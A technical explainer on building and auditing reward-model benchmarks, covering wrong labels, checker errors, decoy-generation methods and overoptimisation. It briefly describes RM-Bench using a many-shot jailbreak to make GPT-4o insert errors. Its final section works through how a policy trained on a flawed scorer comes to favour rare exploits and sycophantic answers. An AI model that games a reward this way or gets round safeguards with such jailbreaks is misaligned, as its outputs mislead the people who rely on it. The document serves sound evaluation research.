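If errors are random and the tester knows their rate, the tester can reverse the formula above to recover the true accuracy. This does not work for blind spots, because the error rate then depends on the item. Training has the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a correction for noisy rewards that worked when errors depended only on whether a response was right. The correction failed on labels built from a model's own wrong answers, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

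### How many benchmark labels are wrong?

Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels by comparing the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench. They used item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. The probability that a model of ability $\theta$ agrees with the label is

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, $c$ is the level of agreement among very weak models, and $d$ is the level among arbitrarily strong ones. As ability increases, agreement on a hard item should rise towards $d = 1$ if the label is correct and fall if it is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item with $d = 1$ and with $d = 0$, and flagged it if $d = 0$ fit better.

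The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. GPT-5.4, combining the judgements of several strong models, rated 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures imply that about 6 or 7% of all items had bad labels and that the method missed over 40% of those. Both the flagging and the rating rely on language models, so if strong models share a misconception, both steps would mark a correct label as wrong.

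The most common cause of bad items was how developers had built them. For the etiquette item, an older automatic judge had chosen the "true" answer. *RM-Bench* often pairs a brief response marked as true with a detailed one containing a planted mistake, and the detailed response may still be more useful. Other labels came unchanged from older datasets, including faulty reasoning in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The rest had no single best answer.

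The error rate also depends on how detailed the labels are. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work. Five reviewers checked them all and changed the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict on only five. But they corrected more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, on 129 of the records that stayed "unsafe", or about a quarter of them.

The maths items in the first RewardBench come from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human labels for the steps of maths solutions, which has a reported error rate of about 20%. Gupta and Joshi repeat this figure, but they cite the paper that introduced GRPO, a training algorithm, rather than an audit of the dataset. They don't say how many labels anyone checked or what counted as an error, so the figure is only a rough guide. Users have also questioned the labels. The dataset's GitHub discussions, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues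 and pull requests*, include one titled "Question about the correctness of step-level rating".

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced PRM800K, reports that before the main phase, each labeller had to answer 30 test questions for which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. In that phase, the developers mostly showed labellers solutions with wrong final answers, but errors in automatic grading let some correct solutions through.

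### Why the hardest items are often mislabelled

Choosing items because good scorers fail them also selects for wrong labels. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, 30 of them mislabelled, and a scorer is truly right 95% of the time. It will fail about 49 of the correctly labelled pairs and about 29 of the mislabelled ones. The mislabelled pairs are 3% of the benchmark but about 37% of the failures. For a scorer that is right 99% of the time, they would be about 75% of the failures.

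Image recognition provides a real example. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of hard-to-classify images. For the five best models, 31% to 37% of errors were on images that two judges both considered mislabelled. Accepting the judges' labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. Accepting more answers cannot lower a score, so part of the rise may come from lenient marking.

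### How often are automatic checkers wrong?

Many decoys are responses that an automatic checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report the following error rates for two kinds of checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |

A checker's mistakes can put wrong answers among the "true" ones and right answers among the decoys. The share of rejected responses that are right grows as the model writing them improves. If the rule-based checker rejects 10.4% of the model's right answers, about 29% of the rejected responses are right when the model answers 80% of problems correctly, and about 66% are right when it answers 95% correctly.

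In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. If a tester drew three decoys at random from such a pool, all three would be wrong only 23% of the time. Malik and colleagues checked every maths item in *RewardBench 2* by hand for this reason.

A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were all mathematically equal to the reference. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

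### How to get better labels

For computer programs, the tester can run the code, which removes most questions of style, but the result is only as good as the tests. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, because the original tests had let wrong programs through. Extra tests can also be too strict. On another benchmark, MBPP, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong. A tester should therefore run the true answer through the same tests and check that each decoy fails for a reason stated in the prompt.

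Formal proof gives stronger evidence for mathematics. In the proof-checking language Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies every step, so the tester doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so someone still has to compare the two. Gupta and Joshi cite one system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

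Where neither method applies, testers need human annotators. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had a second person label 20% of the solutions. The researchers then discarded about 20% of the data by removing problems that annotators had called ambiguous and work by annotators who often disagreed with others. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), several human experts marked the first error, if any, in each of 3,400 maths solutions. These labels also expose right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

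Several language models can't replace several experts well if they make the same mistakes. By one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Unanimous verdicts still seem more reliable than single ones. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges to find label errors in the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Other models, which had been through alignment training, disagreed with the benchmark's label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, and on 87% to 95% where judges from three model families all agreed that the label was wrong.

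When labellers disagree, another expert can adjudicate. The adjudicator should not know which answer the benchmark marked as true or which one a scorer preferred. The tester should also send the adjudicator a random sample of the items that scorers passed, because if only one scorer's failures are reviewed, every correction raises that scorer's result. Adjudicators can be wrong too. *TamilEOT* reports three clips on which all seven labellers disagreed with the human listener, and replaying them showed that the listener had been wrong each time.

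*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites HLE-Verified, a revision of the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, which sorts items into verified, revised and uncertain. A decoy test can similarly put items that remain unsettled in an "undecidable" class, leave them out of the main score and report how many there are. If 5% of items are undecidable and a scorer passes 88% of the others, its accuracy on the whole set is between 83.6% and 88.6%, depending on how the undecidable items turn out. Another scorer within that range might be just as good. The tester should record why each item is undecidable, because testers may be tempted to put difficult near misses in this class when another hour's work would settle them.

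## How should decoys for a reward model be generated?

A tester can collect mistakes that language models make on their own or produce mistakes deliberately. Collected mistakes are realistic, but the tester has to find them and show that they are wrong. With deliberate mistakes, the tester already knows the answer is wrong, but it may look unlike anything a policy would write. The table applies five common methods to one prompt: "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey?" The right answer is 1 hour 35 minutes.

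| Method | Example of a decoy | Artefact it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Sample several models and check the answers | Subtracts 9.40 from 11.15 as decimals, gets 1.75 and answers 1 hour 45 minutes | Weaker models write most of the decoys |
| Ask a model to insert a subtle error | Counts 30 minutes from 9:40 to 10:00 and answers 1 hour 45 minutes | The errors are all of a few typical kinds |
| Change a few words | Turns "1 hour 35 minutes" into "1 hour 25 minutes" | The new words clash with the rest of the text |
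| Answer an altered prompt | Gives the time for a train that arrives at 11:50 | The response mentions the altered detail |
| Break a rule that code can check | Writes "ninety-five minutes" when the prompt asks for digits | Obeying the rule makes the true answer worse in other ways |

### Sampling wrong answers

One method is to sample several responses to the same prompt and check which are correct. *RM-Bench* used it for maths and code, sampling responses from GPT-4o, then checking the maths against an answer key and running the programs on test cases. It kept one right and one wrong response per prompt and dropped any prompt that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, which left 228 of the 984 code prompts. Because the same model wrote both responses, a scorer can't pass by recognising the author.

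*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses a design even closer to best-of-N sampling. It takes up to 32 responses from one model and measures the true quality of the one the reward model scores highest.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples four wrong answers per question from the model itself. Models make few mistakes on easy prompts, so when the model keeps answering correctly, the method creates wrong answers by swapping an operator or reversing a sign.

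Prompts from real users usually have no answer key. For the maths domain of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues sampled five responses from each of eight models and took the most common answer as correct. A small language model then compared each response with that answer. It often made mistakes when rounding or units differed, which is one reason the team checked every item by hand.

A majority vote can also be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A tester who relied on the vote would sometimes mark a shared misconception as the true answer and put the correct minority answer among the decoys.

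A pool of models with different abilities creates another problem, because the stronger ones write most of the correct answers. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of prompts correctly and a weak one 20%. The tester samples both equally, then draws one right and one wrong response at random. The strong model writes 80% of the right responses and 20% of the wrong ones. A scorer that always prefers the strong model's style, and guesses when both responses have the same author, will get 80% of pairs right without checking any answers. *RM-Bench* criticises earlier benchmarks for pairing responses from strong and weak models in this way.

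*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that a reward model can learn to detect authorship when human answers are paired with model-written ones. The researchers trained two small reward models on image captions, one on a policy's own captions paired with damaged versions of them, and the other on human captions paired with the policy's. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, the first got 68.9% right and the second got 36.0%, well below chance. The second had learned to tell human writing from model writing, which led it to usually choose the wrong response when neither was human.

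Mixing responses from different models does not always have a large effect. When Malik and colleagues built their factuality items with all four responses from one model, the items were about as hard as those built from a mixed pool, and scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. But they found that reward models slightly favour text by the language model they were built from. Using one model for all the responses to a prompt, and changing the model from prompt to prompt, reduces both effects.

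### Asking for a subtle error

Malik and colleagues produced some of their factuality decoys with a system prompt that told the model to make subtle factual errors. For its chat domain, *RM-Bench* used GPT-4o to write a correct response, then used a "many-shot jailbreak", a prompt full of examples of behaviour the model would normally refuse, to make it add a factual error. People checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained the error, and only 183 of 519 prompts passed.

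Models often do badly when asked to write plausible wrong answers. *FLAWS* (2025) had models insert errors into scientific papers and at first got some superficial or stylistic mistakes, so it had to ask for a flaw in a core idea that a reader could detect from the text alone. *Tricky²* (2026) asks for exactly one new bug in a program and forbids changes to comments or formatting, which could give the bug away. In *FormalRx* (2026), a model produced about 70,000 deliberately faulty translations of mathematical statements into formal language. About 56,000 of them compiled, and 52,521 also passed a second model's check of the error label, so about a quarter of the translations were lost.

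Inserted errors can be real errors and still be too typical. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared model-written bugs with students' own. Annotators thought 84% of the model-written programs were written by humans, and rated their errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5). But faulty conditions and off-by-one boundaries made up 68% of the model's bugs, while 28% of the students' programs fitted none of the named categories. A scorer could therefore do well on the inserted bugs by checking for a few common types of error.

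Reward models seem to detect inserted errors more easily than natural ones. Malik and colleagues built versions of their factuality domain with natural decoys only, with induced decoys only, and with both. The natural-only version was the hardest but yielded fewer items, so they used a mixture of about four natural decoys to five induced ones.

Writers of multiple-choice exams face the same task, and they usually base wrong options on a specific misunderstanding. For a question about the formula H₂O, "hydrogen" and "oxygen" are better wrong options than "carbon" or "helium", because a student who half understands the formula might choose them. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026) had GPT-3.5 write a rationale along with its wrong options. This didn't make the options more misleading. Human raters gave them 3.15 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 3.51 when the model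 saw similar example questions but wrote no rationale, though the raters judged only 30 questions. A stated rationale is still useful because a tester can see from it what is supposed to be wrong with the decoy.

Inserting errors can also change a response's length. In the chat domain of *RM-Bench*, the detailed correct responses average 351 tokens and the detailed decoys average 406, 16% more. In maths, where the developers sampled correct responses and decoys the same way, the averages are 500 and 504.

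### Changing a few words

The smallest possible error is a one-word change. *RM-Bench* illustrates this with the question "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" and scores from one reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B.

| Response | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
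| The wrong sentence plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The factual error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.01 corresponds to a 50.2% chance that the correct response is better, so the reward model barely distinguished correct physics from incorrect physics.

To measure this effect over the whole benchmark, the developers had GPT-4o write each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the correct response with every version of the decoy gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three, both responses have the same style ("normal"). In another three, the correct response has the more elaborate style ("easy"), and in the last three, the decoy does ("hard"). A scorer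 that always preferred the more elaborate style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. The table shows the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, in the chat domain.

| Correct response | Concise decoy | Detailed decoy | Detailed decoy with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

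When both responses were concise, one reward model chose correctly on 153 of 183 chat items (83.6%), but when only the decoy was detailed, it chose correctly on 7 (3.8%). The paper gives the number of chat items as both 183 and 129, and these percentages fit 183. The best reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones across all domains, and 28.4% on hard comparisons in maths.

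The "hard" comparisons are hard for a scorer that favors long, formatted text. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones. A low score on the hard comparisons can also be partly justified, since Land and Bikel found in their audit that a detailed response with one small mistake may be more useful than a single correct sentence. The normal comparisons are the fairest test of whether a scorer detects the error, and the other two show how much style affects its scores.

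The safety domain of *RM-Bench* breaks the rule that both responses should have the same author. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and a version of Llama without safety training wrote the decoys. The Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety, compared with 60.6% in maths and 54.5% in code. *RM-Bench* suggests that reward models are more sensitive to harmful content, which is plausible, but the difference in authorship may also have raised the safety score.

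Minimal edits also work for long records. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests reward models on records of AI agents using tools. For some decoys, the developers take a highly rated record and change a little of the agent's text, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged. They make others by fixed rules, such as dropping one of the user's constraints or making a mistake in a budget.

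Wu and colleagues found that an edit can change a score even when it preserves the meaning. The tester can control for this by also making a harmless edit of the same size to the true answer. If the scorer penalises "entanglement" no more than a neutral synonym elsewhere in the sentence, it has reacted to the edit rather than the error.

Making several decoys by minimal edits of the true answer creates a subtler artefact for judges that see all the candidates together. If each of three decoys changes a different word, the true answer has the majority wording wherever the four texts differ, so a judge could identify it by comparing the texts, without knowing any physics. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't make this comparison. Changing the same word in every decoy, to "entanglement" in one, "interference" in another and "tunnelling" in the third, removes the clue.

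### Answering an altered prompt

A decoy can be an answer to a slightly different question. Such an answer is usually fluent and internally correct, and wrong only for the original prompt. For the Focus domain of *RewardBench 2*, a language model made small changes to each user's prompt, and other models answered the changed versions. Three of these answers served as decoys alongside one ordinary answer to the original prompt.

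Malik and colleagues checked this method by hand, but they didn't check every item it produced. Some decoys may therefore also be good answers to the original prompt. If the user asks for a cheap dinner recipe and the altered prompt asks for a quick one, the "wrong" recipe may be both cheap and quick. The alteration can also be too obvious. Half of the 21 leading scorers in their results got more than 94% on Focus, so many of these decoys were probably easy to spot.

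Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, kept the responses fixed and changed the prompts. They had models write four responses to each prompt, differing in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. Another model call then wrote four new prompts, each suited to only one of the responses. For a terse, formal definition of armed robbery, the new prompt was a request for a precise legal definition. For a longer, casual definition, it was a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

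In this design, each response is the true answer once and a decoy three times, so any artefacts in the responses themselves cancel out. A scorer that ignores the prompt will choose the same response all four times and be right once, which is the chance level of 25%. The best of 24 reward models got about 49%. However, the benchmark tests whether a response suits the request, which is more a matter of taste than whether it is true.

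### Breaking a rule that code can check

Some instructions can be checked objectively. For the Precise Instruction Following domain of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues added a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" to users' prompts, sampled responses from five strong models, and checked each response with a short program. Each item has one response that obeys the rule and three that break it.

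The labels are as reliable as the program, but the comparison can still be unfair. A clumsy response without the letter u may be worse than an excellent one with it, and the scorer has no instructions about whether quality or the rule matters more. Malik and colleagues therefore took all the responses to one prompt from the same model, so that their general quality would be similar. They removed rules that badly damaged the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and rules that made no sense for the prompt. They also checked by hand that obeying the rule hadn't spoiled the true answer.

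### How *RewardBench 2* combines the methods

No single method covers all the mistakes a policy might make, so *RewardBench 2* uses several. Its developers kept 1,865 of about 3,000 initial prompts. About 70% of those kept are unpublished questions from real users, so language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The responses come from 20 models and some human writers. The last column of the table gives the median accuracy of the 21 leading scorers.

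| Domain | Items | Source of the decoys | Check | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural and induced errors | Two language models | 76.2% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Natural failures to obey a rule | Program, then people | 45.0% |
| Maths | 183 | Natural errors | Majority vote, then people | 70.5% |
| Safety | 450 | Natural and induced failures | Language model with written criteria, then people | 92.2% |
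| Focus | 495 | Answers to altered prompts | Method only | 94.2% |
| Ties | 102 | Written by hand with help from models | People | 81.1% |

The two domains with only natural errors have the lowest medians. This fits the finding that induced errors are easier, but the domains also differ in subject, and the Ties domain has its own scoring rule for questions with several right answers.

In the safety domain, most recent models responded correctly, so the developers had to add older and deliberately unsafe models to get enough decoys. This brings back the risk that a scorer can recognise which answers came from weaker models. Human checking also missed some bad labels. Land and Bikel flagged six safety items, including one whose "true" answer refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* scene on copyright grounds while a decoy writes an outline.

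In the factuality domain, the developers kept only items on which two judges agreed, and so discarded roughly 30% of them. GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses in each item.

Judges disagree more often on hard items, so filtering out disagreements makes the benchmark easier. For example, a benchmark might have 500 easy items and 500 hard ones, each with two possible labels. Each judge might be right on 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, with independent mistakes.

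| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 712 |
| Share of hard items | 50% | 36% |
| Wrong labels, all items | 22.5% | 11% |
| Wrong labels, hard items | 40% | 31% |

The filter halves the share of wrong labels, but it removes nearly half of the hard items, and almost a third of those that remain still have the wrong label. Real judges do worse because their mistakes are not independent. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than weak ones did, so choosing two excellent judges does not solve the problem.

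Whether a judge agrees with a label can also depend on how the question is put to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the labelled answer on every factuality item that survived the filter, but it got only 73.3% of those items right when Malik and colleagues later tested it as a scorer. The prompts were different, and a judge that rates responses one at a time often gives several the same rating. A single verdict from each judge is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

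The alternative is to resolve disagreements, as Zhou and Li did by having two models review each item and a third settle the cases where they differed. They also checked maths answers and ran code automatically, and inspected a random 20% of the items by hand. Resolving disagreements keeps more of the hard items, but their labels then depend on the third model. If the budget allows, a person should settle these cases instead.

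### Two sampling faults

A large set of decoys can still contain little information. Handl and colleagues found an example in a protein set made with molecular dynamics, which simulates how a molecule moves over time. The set contained 1,251 snapshots from each of five simulations. Its creators had concluded that energy correlated much better with RMSD when the energy function included the surrounding water.

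Handl and colleagues repeated the comparison with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts how many pairs of structures two measures rank in the same order. The table gives the results for three ways of using the data.

| Data | With water | Without water |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,255 snapshots | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Each simulation separately | −0.14 to 0.50 | −0.28 to 0.38 |
| Averages of the five simulations | 0.6 | 0.0 |

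Successive snapshots are nearly identical, so most of the overall correlation came from where the five simulations lay relative to each other. The set was closer to five independent observations than to 6,255. With five independent points, a tau of 0.6 or more occurs by chance about 12% of the time.

Repeated samples from one language model are similar, since many will contain the same mistake in different words. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a scorer's results on two decoys for the same prompt, where each result is a pass or a fail. Then $n$ decoys give about as precise an estimate of pairwise accuracy on that prompt as

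$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.3, then 32 decoys are worth about 3.1, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. The tester should group wrong responses by the mistake they make and keep one from each group. Adding more models helps less than it seems if they share misconceptions, as they did on Colombian law. Adding more prompts helps most.

The second fault comes from adding near misses on purpose, as Tsai and colleagues did. These additions inflated the results of the consensus scorer that Handl and colleagues tested. Its rank correlation with true quality was below 0.5 for 22 of 30 proteins without the near misses, but for only 3 with them. For one protein, the correlation went from negative to strongly positive. The near misses had crowded the region around the native structure, and the scorer favored structures there because the region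 was crowded.

The same can happen with text. Say a policy writes 20 solutions to a problem: 5 are right, 9 share one misconception, and 6 contain assorted errors. A scorer that gives higher scores to responses that resemble the others will rank the misconception first. If the tester adds ten near misses, each a correct solution with one altered step, 15 solutions are now correct or nearly so, and the scorer's ranking improves. Nobody adds near misses when the scorer is in use, so it will rank the misconception first again.

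For scorers that rate each response alone, adding near misses usually makes a benchmark understate accuracy on a policy's actual mistakes. If a scorer ranks the true answer above 60% of near misses and 95% of cruder errors, and near misses make up 10% of a policy's mistakes, its pairwise accuracy on those mistakes is 91.5%. On a benchmark where half the decoys are near misses, it is 77.5%. Near misses are still worth adding because they show where a scorer fails, but the tester should report results separately for each level of difficulty. Users can then weight the results by how often their own policy makes each kind of mistake.

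Handl and colleagues point out that results from a pool of decoys made by different programs apply only to pools with the same mixture. Similarly, a reward model's average score over the six domains of *RewardBench 2* does not describe its accuracy on any particular policy's outputs.

### Building one item, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "A shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now?" The rise takes the price to £100 and the cut takes it to £75.

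1. **Generate both sides by the same process.** The tester samples 16 responses from one model with identical settings. An automatic checker accepts nine and rejects seven. Of the rejected ones, three answer £80, two £60, one £100, and one "seventy-five pounds". The tester keeps one response per answer, since the three that say £80 make the same mistake.

2. **Grade the decoys.** *New statistical potential for quality assessment of protein models* recommends a balanced range of difficulty unless the test has a special purpose. The £100 response stops halfway and the £60 response ignores the rise, so both are easy. The £80 response assumes that equal percentages cancel out, a common misconception, so it is of medium difficulty. There is no near miss. The tester has the same model insert one slip into another of its correct solutions, which now says that 100 − 25 = 85.

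3. **Match length and format.** The £80 response is only one sentence long, because it takes no work to say that the changes cancel. The model rewrites every response, including the true answer, as three short steps with the answer on the last line. The tester then compares each rewrite with its original to make sure that the model hasn't repaired a mistake or added one.

4. **Verify the labels.** Two people who don't know which response is marked as true solve the problem and write down what is wrong with each decoy. Neither finds anything wrong with "seventy-five pounds". No expert can separate it from the true answer, so the tester drops it.

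5. **Run the artefact checks.** These include scoring by style alone and hiding the question. They need many items, so the tester runs them on the whole benchmark and returns to step 3 if length or layout predicts the right answer.

6. **Try the decoys on a panel of scorers.** The table shows how many of 20 scorers rank each remaining decoy below the true answer.

| Decoy | Grade | Scorers that reject it | Decision |
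|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | Easy | 20 | Drop |
| £60 | Easy | 17 | Keep |
| £80 | Medium | 14 | Keep |
| £85 | Near miss | 8 | Keep |

The £100 decoy can't distinguish between the scorers, so it doesn't help rank them. The tester keeps the £85 decoy, even though most scorers fail on it, because both people found the mistake at once. If they had missed it too, the tester would have gone back to step 4.

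The panel should not include the scorers that the benchmark will later rank. Keeping only the decoys that fool one scorer makes that scorer look worse than its rivals, just as an energy function looks worse on decoys from a search that used it. For an existing benchmark, the tester can look for useless items in published results, such as the item-level results for 188 scorers on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

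The finished item has one true answer and three decoys, and the tester stores each decoy with its source, mistake and grade. When a new reward model fails the item, its developer can see whether the decoy it scored above the true answer contains the misconception about percentages or a subtraction error.

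## What about wrong answers that appear only when something optimises against the scorer?

Developers usually collect a benchmark's decoys before anyone trains a policy on the scorers under test, so the decoys are wrong answers that language models write by default. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common, including any exploits, which are responses the scorer badly overrates. An exploit too rare to appear in the benchmark can become the policy's usual answer, so a scorer can pass every item and still produce a bad policy.

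### From one in a million to more than half

The size of the effect follows from the formula for the ideal policy, in which each response's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing the reward $r$ as $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$ and merging the logarithms turns the training objective for any policy $q$ into

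$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived this result in the 2000s and language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely independently.

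Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time and writes one particular exploit once in a million samples. The scorer gives the correct answer 5 points, the exploit 15, and ordinary wrong answers 0. With β = 1, the ideal policy is as follows.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 1% | 5 | 1.48 | 26% |
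| Exploit | 0.0001% | 15 | 3.27 | 57% |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 99% | 0 | 0.99 | 17% |

A tester who draws 10,000 samples from the starting policy has about a 1% chance of seeing the exploit. If it doesn't appear, the sample contains about 100 correct answers and 9,900 ordinary wrong ones, and the scorer ranks every pair correctly. The tester would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit. The scorer's average error on the starting policy's responses is also tiny, because a 15-point error on one response in a million adds only 0.000015.

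The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't prevent this. If the policy raises the exploit's probability from one in a million to 57%, the penalty for each use is β times the logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities. That is about 13.3 points, less than the 15 the policy gets from the exploit. A higher β increases the penalty.

| β | True answer | Exploit | Average reward |
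|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.002% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 0.2% | 0.57 |
| 1.2 | 33.9% | 14.1% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 25.8% | 56.9% | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 99.998% | 15.0 |

A single bad score causes overoptimisation here. As β falls, the true answer's share rises to about 35% near β = 1.15 and then collapses, while the average reward keeps rising.

In general, the exploit overtakes the true answer when its lead in reward exceeds

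$$\beta \,\ln\left(\frac{\text{starting probability of the true answer}}{\text{starting probability of the exploit}}\right)$$

With these starting probabilities, the threshold is 9.2 points at β = 1 but only 0.46 points at β = 0.05, the value in most of Malik and colleagues' training runs. At this lower β, even an exploit with a starting probability of one in a trillion would need a lead of 1.15 points.

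Real training only approximates this optimum. A policy can't learn an exploit it never samples, and a short run may not sample it. But many exploits are habits that work on any prompt, so a run over thousands of prompts has many chances to find one. A policy may also reach an exploit gradually, if milder versions of the habit score a little higher than ordinary responses. Best-of-N sampling is much safer in this example, because the exploit would appear in only about one in 60,000 batches of 16.

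Simulations can miss the problem too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the ideal policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, so no response outside that pool can get any probability. In the example above, more than 99% of such pools would lack the exploit, and the calculation would then give the true answer about 60% of the probability instead of 26%.

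### Where to look for the missing errors

Labelling more ordinary samples does little to correct a scorer with rare but large errors. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with trivia questions in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A user said they believed a wrong answer, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B had to choose between that answer and the correct one. It was wrong on 3.1% of the questions. The scorer was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. Because each question had only two possible answers, the researchers calculated the ideal policy exactly instead of training one, and its error rate was 37.7% at β = 0.25 (they use the inverse, 4).

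They then replaced the scorer's ratings with true labels on a sample of answers and recalculated the policy. When they drew the sample from the original model, 97% of the answers were correct, and the scorer had not overrated those. After 256 labels, the policy's error rate was still above 33%.

Their alternative, envelope sampling, concentrates on responses that training could make common. They calculate the highest probability that each response could reach if the policy were trained on any scorer close to the current one, then draw responses in proportion to that probability. Half of the draws were now wrong answers, and 256 labels cut the error rate to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 answers took about 450 draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model. The method also reduced invented vital signs in a test with clinical notes and real training. It assumes that the current scorer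 is fairly close to the truth, which a tester usually can't check.

A simpler approach is to train a policy on the scorer and label what it writes. This finds the worst exploit but can hide the others. Suppose two exploits start out equally rare and their scores differ by one point. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy would write the lower-scoring one about twice for every billion uses of the higher-scoring one. The developer would see the second exploit only after correcting the first and training again.

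### Searching on the scorer under test

Protein scientists met this problem early, because a prediction program searches for shapes that its energy function scores well. Because Rosetta built Tsai and colleagues' decoys by this kind of search, the energy function that guided the search scored the native structure 0.82 standard deviations worse than the average decoy. If the decoys' energies follow a normal distribution, about 79% of the decoys scored better than the native structure.

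The search had optimised two terms most strongly, one for each amino acid's surroundings and one for pairs of amino acids. The native structure scored 1.22 and 1.14 standard deviations worse than average on these terms, but 1.38 standard deviations better on a term for the orientation of strands. The complete function could still pick out the better decoys, with an enrichment of 1.60. A search can therefore find many wrong answers that score better than the true one, even when the scorer can still tell better wrong answers from worse ones.

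Tsai and colleagues also found what would now be called an exploit. They tried an energy term that penalised polar atoms buried inside the protein, where the atoms cannot interact with water. In some cases, the minimisation lowered the penalty by unfolding the protein.

Handl and colleagues found that giving a term extra weight during the search can reverse its correlation with RMSD. They suggest that once the search has improved the term as far as is reasonable, it can improve it further only by making something else worse. One term, which penalises overlapping atoms, lost its correlation without reversing. Its lowest possible value is zero, and with enough weight nearly all the decoys scored zero, so the term could no longer separate them.

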